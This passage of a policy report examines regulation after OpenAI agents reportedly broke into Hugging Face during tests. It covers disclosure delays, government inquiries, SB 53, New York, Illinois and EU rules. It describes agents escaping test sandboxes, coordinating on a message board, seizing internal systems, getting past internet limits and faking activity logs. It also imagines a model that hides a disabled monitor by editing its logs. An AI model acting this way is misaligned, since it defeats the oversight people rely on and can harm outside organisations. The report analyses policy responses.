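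OpenAI also has software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It covered many of the company's large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says the version it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI made it itself after improving its monitoring with hindsight.

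Better alarms might not have been enough, because people at OpenAI had seen something wrong in May, June and early July, and each time the work continued. The company has since written clearer rules on who can stop a test. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model that had led the attack, a research model it had never intended to release. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its newest models intended for release. It kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August. No regulator ordered these steps or had to approve the restart.

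### Other incidents, and how long the public waited

Other developers disclosed similar incidents. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests back to April. Meta had made a similar disclosure by mid-September, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*.

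In late September, OpenAI also disclosed that agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The same week, it reported that an agent in training had got past its internet restrictions, an episode that Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates to 20 September.

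| Incident | Happened | Company found it | Public learned of it | Wait from start to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: models enter three organisations' systems | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Three months or more |
| OpenAI: message board and internet access during training | From 12 May | Late May | August | Nearly three months or more |
| OpenAI: agents take control of an internal service | 26 June | 5 July | August | Five weeks or more |
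| OpenAI: break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI: agents take control of a research cluster | 19 July | 19 July | August | About two weeks or more |
| OpenAI: agent in training gets past internet restrictions | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | Five days or less |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to recognise it, and then one day to tell the public. A team noticed the message board activity within about two weeks, but the public did not hear of it for at least two more months. OpenAI most likely disclosed the Hugging Face attack faster because Hugging Face had already announced that it was a victim. When agents damaged only OpenAI's own systems, no outsider could raise the alarm. OpenAI may have reported the September episode quickly because a Senate subcommittee and California's attorney general were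 investigating the company by then.

These are only the incidents that companies found and chose to reveal. A rise in reports could mean that models are getting harder to contain, or that companies have started looking for incidents.

### Who investigated

Members of the House made the first demands. On 10 August, nineteen of them asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule hearings with Altman and Amodei. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led a group that wrote to both companies asking for records, though a letter from individual members is not legally binding. OpenAI missed Casar's deadline of 24 August and sent some of the logs a week later, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Casar complained that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release.

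On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he asked OpenAI 16 questions and demanded answers and documents by 1 October. He called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour.

Hawley relied on METR's findings, but MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that METR did not establish when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing. OpenAI's own report supports him better, because it shows that staff knew on 27 June that agents were using an improvised message board and let the test run. But nothing in the report suggests that anyone knew of the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. The evidence fits a charge that OpenAI resumed dangerous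 tests after inadequate repairs, though it doesn't show that the company knowingly let the attack continue.

Participants in the subcommittee's 30 September hearing disagreed about the remedy. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Hawley wanted AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers, while Chris Painter, METR's president, asked for more public reporting of capabilities, safeguards and incidents. The hearing ended without agreement on a next step.

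Liability has a weakness in a case like this one, because a company pays in proportion to the harm it does, and the known harm to Hugging Face was modest. The incident was alarming because of what similar agents might do elsewhere, and nobody can sue over harm that hasn't happened. A duty to report would cover near misses, but it would not compensate victims. Liability can compensate them, and it gives companies a reason to prevent damage even when no rule tells them how.

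The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating the dangers that products from Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories may pose to consumers. A senior official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls it the first official American enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents.

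The states went further than Congress. Attorney General Bonta of California announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he says developers have a legal duty to ensure their models do not carry out cyberattacks, during testing as well as after release. The 2025 restructuring agreement already gave Bonta quarterly access to OpenAI's managers, but a subpoena lets him demand documents. Iowa's attorney general led a 15-state group that also asked OpenAI for information.

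Florida sought the strongest intervention. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a court granted the injunction, it would be blocking that work with a power that no legislature had written for AI.

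On 19 November three representatives founded the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) cites the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as reasons for it. The caucus will endorse and draft bills, advise other members' offices, and hold briefings with developers, experts and officials after a serious incident. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) notes that seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, although the White House opposes regulation. One of the three co-chairs is also a Republican. A caucus is an informal group that can invite a company to explain itself, but only a committee can compel testimony or send a bill to the floor.

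### The theory of focusing events

Political scientists have long studied why only some disasters change the law. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. The shared timing matters because it gives the industry little chance to shape the account of the event before its critics hear of it. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event's effect depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use it.

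John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains what those groups need to have ready. Kingdon describes three largely independent streams: problems that people recognise, proposals that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as elections and the views of leaders. A law becomes likely when all three meet, which he calls a policy window. Windows close quickly, and few people can design a good law in that time, so advocates tend to attach a proposal they already have to whatever problem has caught the public's attention.

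The standard American example is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989. Congress had debated oil spill liability since the 1970s without agreeing on a comprehensive law. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, 17 months after the spill, and drew heavily on earlier bills.

The Hugging Face break-in meets most of Birkland's conditions. It was sudden and apparently unprecedented, and it pointed to worse harms than it caused. It fits the timing condition poorly, because OpenAI staff had seen the message board in May and the public learned the story in stages between July and September.

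New information revived official attention after July. The first letters from Congress came 20 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Hawley's came after 50 days, but only two weeks after METR had published the numbers he quoted. The day before his letter, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused the two companies of caring more about beating each other than about safety. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes lawmakers as responding to Coxon as well as to the break-in. Much of the new information was public because OpenAI had given outsiders access. A company that saw this might well keep its next incident secret, which is a good argument for making incident reports compulsory.

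In Kingdon's terms, the problem was now plain and the proposals existed, but the political conditions were missing. On 13 September Johnson said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the industry to write the rules, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. The next day President Trump argued that the government already had enough authority over AI companies and that restrictions could help China. On 15 September ten representatives from both parties asked House leaders to take up legislation at once, and pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already reported. The House then left a day early for a recess that would last until after the midterm elections, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* notes.

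The record is consistent with the theory, but that is weak support, because the theory could also explain the opposite outcome by whether the three streams met. A simpler explanation fits the facts equally well: the steps taken so far needed few people to agree, while a statute needs many. An attorney general issued a subpoena, a chairman held a hearing, and a few members founded a caucus. A statute needs majorities in both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and none had passed by the start of December. Judging by the *Exxon Valdez*, though, less than five months is too soon to say the incident failed as a focusing event.

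### What the break-in did not cause

The FTC's investigation may not have been a response to the break-in. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident. If so, the break-in could have changed only what the investigators ask and how urgently.

The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on disclosure and audits, grew from a June draft, but the July break-in may still have changed its contents. By the end of November, one of its two authors, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents. Kingdon would expect roughly this, since an existing proposal was adapted somewhat to fit a new problem. Trahan's other additions include audits of recursive self-improvement,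 which has little to do with the break-in.

It is harder to tell whether the break-in led to the caucus. Its founders cite the break-in, but they might have founded the caucus anyway, since they announced it 16 days after elections in which AI had been an issue, and one of them, Don Beyer, had led the letter of 15 September. The clearest effects of the break-in are Hawley's inquiry and California's investigation, because the officials behind both named it as their reason for acting. However, Mother Jones doubts that the Senate inquiry is more than "a mild concession" to growing opposition to the industry.

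### If the next incident is worse

Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the break-in and Coxon's resignation did more than any other events to build support in Congress, but not enough to override a presidential veto of strong rules or change Trump's mind. He guesses that doing either would take another demonstration at least as shocking, such as an attack that interrupts services ordinary people use or, at the extreme, a pandemic caused by AI.

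Wiblin expects a law passed after a severe incident to differ from the proposals so far, which try to improve safety while interfering with companies as little as possible. An angry public, he argues, might regard interference as a benefit in itself. Most of the legislators involved would know less about AI than those who work on it today, and they would need a message simple enough to explain to voters. He guesses the slogan would be "ban superintelligence". He therefore wants specialists to draft good legislation now, while they have time to think.

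The opposite worry is that lawmakers will rush. Dickinson and Frazier argue for waiting because early laws cut learning short, and that argument is stronger against a law that Congress writes in a panic. In the last week of July, the public knew that models had escaped from a test that ran with reduced safeguards. Banning such tests would have been an obvious response, but it would have stopped developers from measuring what their models can do at full strength, which safety frameworks depend on. By the end of August, the public also knew that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings and had not run its monitors on the tests. Those facts suggest a narrower rule requiring developers to monitor internal tests and name someone with the authority to stop them.

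Five weeks of investigation therefore made a better law possible, which is an argument for patience but a weaker one for waiting years. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the break-in was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". If she is right, a legislature that waits for a clearer case may have to act after a catastrophe, in the conditions Wiblin describes.

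Lawmakers also learn the facts slowly. Four months after the break-in, and twelve weeks after METR counted about 700 attackers, the House caucus announcement still attributed it to "an experimental OpenAI agent". A rule for containing one agent might do nothing about hundreds that share what they learn. Even specialists who start drafting rules now would have an incomplete record. Wiblin complains that OpenAI still has not fully explained how agents took over its research cluster, and he wants Congress to make company staff answer questions about it under oath.

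## State laws that require openness: California, New York and Illinois

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California already had a law, SB 53, requiring developers to report serious AI safety incidents, but state officials decided that the break-in did not qualify. Under SB 53, companies choose their own safeguards, must publish them, and can be fined for not following them. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and Illinois also requires an audit. Congress could override all three laws by statute.

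### Which developers SB 53 covers

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, as well as a stricter one, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes the first training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A general-purpose model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations in the first run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore qualifies, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

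Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties fall on large developers. Smaller ones must still publish a short report on each model and tell the state about critical incidents, but the clause on fines names only large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would apparently face no fine under this law.

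The revenue test spares start-ups, but revenue is a rough measure of danger. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing could train a very capable model and still count as small. From the start of 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change these definitions.

### What the developer must publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company defines and tests for dangerous levels of capability, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The law does not set the capability thresholds or safeguards itself. A company may change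 its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, no later than the model's release. Every report must list basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. System cards, the technical documents that companies already publish with their models, count as transparency reports if they contain the required information.

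A company must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, so a model that stays inside the company never needs one. One example is the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI never intended to release. Large developers send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential. An earlier draft of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis.

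A company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not assign anyone to check the redactions routinely.

### What counts as a catastrophe, and as an incident

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human supervision to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person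 did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Lost share value does not count as damage, and the definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

Developers must report critical safety incidents, of which there are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
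- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The Assembly's analysis lists this narrowing among legislators' changes to the bill. As a result, a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights of the country's most capable model, and the developer would not have to tell California unless the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe.

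If near misses go unreported, the state loses most of the information it could learn from. Suppose, for illustration, that one escape in a hundred injures somebody. After 50 escapes, an agency that hears only about injuries has a 61% chance (0.99 to the power of 50) of having heard nothing, and it might reasonably conclude that models don't escape.

### Employees and fines

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or is breaking the law. If the employee shows in court that the warning contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the warning. Large developers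 must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

California's new whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. An engineer who finds a problem outside her work is therefore less well protected than a colleague on the safety team. The new protection also does not cover warning a journalist.

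Only the attorney general can sue for fines, which run up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. The original maximum was $10 million. A company can be fined for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false statement about its compliance, or breaking its own framework. False statements are excused if they were reasonable and made in good faith, but this exception does not cover breaking the framework.

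### An imagined incident

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 engineers at a large developer find that a model they use to write code has been editing its activity logs for two weeks to hide that it had switched off a monitoring program. This did not happen during a test for deception, and no one was hurt.

The model deceived the developer to escape monitoring, and did so outside a test. The developer makes the first judgement about whether this shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If it decides that the event qualifies, it has until 16 March to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The report gives the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. If the developer had found an imminent risk of death or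 serious injury, it would have had 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

The office must review the report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies. The report is exempt from disclosure under California's public records law. CalMatters (2025) points out that even the copy legislators see may omit material the company has claimed as a trade secret.

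The public might first hear of the event ten months later, in the office's January 2028 annual report. That report contains only anonymous totals, so readers would not learn which company or model was involved. If the company later released the model, it would have to publish a transparency report summarising the risk assessment, which might mention the event. It would not have to publish this report if it kept the model for its own staff.

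The company might instead decide that catastrophic risk had not increased, and report nothing. The state would then depend on an employee, a leak or a suspicious outsider to learn of the event. If the attorney general found out and disagreed with the company's judgement, the company could face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report.

The answer would be clearer with different facts. If the company had lost control of the model and the model had shut down a hospital's computers, causing a patient's death, the company would have to report the incident regardless of the wider risk. If the model had instead caused $900 million of damage with no injuries and no deception, the company could argue that the event fell below the threshold.

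### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. Its definitions, duties and penalties originally differed markedly from California's. The March 2026 amendment aligned the two laws, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this harmonisation rather than a patchwork, and a developer can probably now write one framework for both states. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* explains that New York, like California, requires a developer that changes its framework to publish the revised version and a justification within 30 days.

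New York sets a shorter reporting deadline than California. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, her office announced that developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. In the imagined case, that could mean reporting by 4 March instead of 16 March, so a company subject to both laws will in practice have to meet New York's deadline. Hochul's office also announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so it is used to examining companies and handling their secrets, whereas California sends its reports to an agency that mainly handles emergencies.

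Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent third party to audit each developer's safety practices every year from 2028. No other American jurisdiction requires such audits. Dunne (2026) describes the law as the third part of what looks like a deliberately coordinated set with shared scope and definitions. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so the attack did not prompt the audit requirement, which is the most demanding duty in any of these laws.

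The Illinois auditors will check whether a company complies with its framework, so they will have little to assess if the framework contains few commitments. An audit's usefulness also depends on who conducts it, which two other California laws address.

### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates who may perform audits, but neither law requires developers to have one. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of AI systems' compliance with state law must register. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out the conditions. Auditors may not have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility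 at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Each report must state the audit's limits and whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher rank for auditors. The state can designate an auditor that shows expertise in assessing AI risks as an independent verification organisation. Developers get a modest benefit from using one. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, and lawyers don't yet know how much protection that gives.

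These rules might not cover an investigation like METR's at OpenAI, because METR was studying the agents' behaviour, not compliance with a state law. If they did, the state would have to decide whether METR's free access to OpenAI's models impaired its objectivity. According to an article republished by the California State Senate, the investigators also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An evaluator that can't afford its tools without the company's help is not fully independent, although the access was hardly a bribe, since the investigation used it up.

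On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to bring forward much of the work on both laws into 2027. He also requested advice by 16 November on stronger measures: verifiers inside frontier companies to check frameworks and risk assessments, a government-verified "kill switch", and wider reporting of incidents in which a developer loses control. The last measure closely matches the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed.

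| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Deadlines | Enforcement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Fines up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Aligned with California | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Incidents: 72 hours | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million; an oversight office | January 2027 |
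| Illinois SB 315 | Shared scope with California and New York | Similar core duties, plus an independent audit | One audit a year | Auditors check compliance | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek state designation | Proof of expertise | Annual report to the state | Suspension or loss of designation | Criteria due by May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Everyone who audits AI compliance with state law | Registration, independence, minimum contents of reports | Changes in details: 90 days | Removal from the registry, referral to the attorney general | Compulsory from January 2029 |

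Other states are moving in the same direction. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks. The lawyer Jonathan Tam notes that Connecticut has chosen a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal reporting of risks.

### Trust but verify

Supporters of these laws argue that governments know too little to write better rules yet, not that publishing a document makes a model safe. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues set out the supporters' reasoning in full.

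They argue that because AI changes so fast, early rules may entrench the wrong methods, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They call this the evidence dilemma. SB 53 is meant to ease it by making companies produce evidence while legislators wait. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design safeguards and explain the reasons behind them. Public bodies then verify the claims, and later laws can build on what those bodies learn. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the same sequence of structured transparency followed by further regulation.

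The reasoning answers part of Dickinson and Frazier's case for waiting, because a duty to disclose cuts learning short much less than a fixed technical standard would. But the reasoning holds only if somebody can check the evidence and it reaches people who can act on it.

SB 53 is weak on the second condition. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues partly agree. They want California to strengthen its system of outside evaluation, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. The project's contributors know the field from inside, but one now works at Anthropic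 and another at the California office that receives the reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

### The first year of SB 53

The first alleged breach came within six weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against such a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared not to have applied them before release. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this one did not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

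OpenAI admitted that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests. It published its clarification in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project replied that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before a release, and its founder called the episode "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

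The dispute shows that the law has some value even without a fine, since outsiders compared a published promise with a published report and found a possible mismatch within days. But it also shows how a company benefits from a loosely worded framework. If the framework had said plainly that high cyber risk alone triggers the safeguards, OpenAI would have had little room to dispute the mismatch.

An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a state Assembly hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

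KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is narrower than that. It applies only to the deception category, and only to tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. METR later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so the break-in was arguably reportable if the deception also showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. The official spoke 16 days before METR published, but the office was still defending the law's limits in September, when it told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

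Legislators also could not say how well companies were obeying the rest of the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405 and chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public may learn a little more after 1 January 2027, when the first annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers are due. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported that Wiener had said in February that it was too soon to judge the law, and that he predicted compulsory audits might return under California's next governor.

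The public learned of the year's most informative incident from the victim, the company and invited investigators, not through SB 53's reporting duty. The new evidence then led to proposals for better rules, roughly as the theory of "trust but verify" predicts. In August OpenAI itself called for an amendment. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

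That wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the agents' seizure of OpenAI's own research cluster or the message board that staff noticed in May, because neither involved a third party's data. Yet the warnings that would have been most useful in June were all internal. OpenAI separately asked for rules to stop models from circumventing a developer's internal controls, but such rules would not necessarily require developers to report these events.

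### Whether compulsory disclosure is worth having

These laws matter because the public can't count on AI companies to disclose enough by choice. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may be because the researchers changed some of the questions and added companies such as DeepSeek. Scores in 2025 varied widely, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and the image company Midjourney at 14.

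The large frontier companies ranked in the middle. The index's researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one. That is a reasonable argument for a legal minimum, but SB 53's minimum does not cover the topics on which companies were most secretive. It requires no public account of their training data, their computing power or the effects of their models after release, so a developer could comply fully and still score badly. Another California law, AB 2013, does require some disclosure about training data.

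The most common objection to these laws is the paperwork they require. R Street, a free-market think tank, puts the RAISE Act in its "AI Terrible Ten". The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two auditor laws because the state would be creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. Cost seems a weak objection to SB 53, which applies mostly to companies with revenue of more than $500 million and lets them use documents they already publish. The objection would be stronger if each state wrote different definitions, but New York and Illinois have so far avoided doing that.

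A more serious version of the objection is that compulsory documents can be worse than voluntary ones, because a company that faces a fine for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less. OpenAI's legally binding framework already leaves out the duty to stop development that its voluntary one contains. Auditors could strengthen this tendency, because vague promises make an audit easier to pass. A legislature could counter it by setting a few minimum safeguards, but it would then need the technical knowledge that these laws are supposed to give it.

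Disclosure can also help attackers. A precise account of how a model escaped its test environment may show others where to look for the same flaw, and a description of how a company protects its model weights would help someone steal them. SB 53 addresses this with redactions and confidential reports. But a state office that holds the internal risk summaries of every large developer is also an attractive target, so the law restricts access to staff with a specific need to know.

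Trade secret claims are harder to judge from outside. Training methods took years and large sums to develop, and a rival could copy some of them from a detailed report. But companies can also use the label to hide embarrassing facts, and CalMatters notes that they commonly use it to withhold information about their models. The duty to describe each redaction is a modest check. Giving an auditor the unredacted version would be a better one, because the auditor could confirm that the missing passage is a trade secret without revealing it.

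### Why none of these laws requires the release of weights

SB 53 treats model weights as something to protect. The framework required under New York's law must likewise describe cybersecurity practices, according to FPF's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Forcing developers to release the weights would remove that protection, and developers could no longer monitor how people use the model or correct a fault in every copy.

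A state that forces a company to reveal trade secrets may also owe it compensation, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that such secrets can be property. For a leading model, the compensation could be billions of dollars.

There is still a case for forcing companies to release their models' weights. Evaluators who have the weights can repeat a company's safety tests and publish the results without waiting for its invitation. Release would also let universities and small firms build on the best models, which would reduce the power of a few companies. And keeping weights secret protects less than it used to. Wiener, who wants frontier developers to slow down, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" because people everywhere can already download and alter countless open models.

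Wiener's remark can also support the opposite conclusion, because he went on to say that we don't fully understand how those models behave or what risks they pose. A large supply of weaker models is a poor reason to release the strongest ones too. If a released model turned out to help with a biological weapon, no law could recall it. The federal government's main study, by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration in 2024, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks. That finding doesn't justify requiring their release, and models have become much more capable since.

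Separating testing from release would resolve much of the disagreement. A law could give approved evaluators full access to a model on the company's own machines, including the right to remove its safeguards and retrain it. That would provide most of the scrutiny without releasing the weights, but it would not help competition, and it would exclude researchers the state had not approved. Compulsory release looks more reasonable for older models. If open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, as Mozilla estimates, a rule that forced release after two years would mostly publish capabilities already available in open models. The public would also learn less about the models that matter most, the ones companies are training now.

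## The European Union's code of practice and the powers behind it

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety plan and follow it. The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the risks those models pose, regardless of what their own plans require. The Act states this duty in a few general lines, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how a company can meet it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

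### Duties for models with systemic risk

The Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). Article 53 requires these companies, which the Act calls providers, to write technical documentation, tell businesses that build on their models what the models can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data.

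Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes the legal definition, which roughly means large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that stems from a model's unusually strong capabilities. The threshold is 10^25 computing operations, according to *EU AI Act*, an online summary of the law. That is a tenth of California's figure. The Commission can also designate other models, for example because they have very many users. The Act has no revenue test, so a start-up with a large enough model has the same four duties as Google. Under Article 55 of the *EU AI Act*, it must:

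- evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

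Releasing a model's weights under an open licence does not exempt the provider from these duties (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

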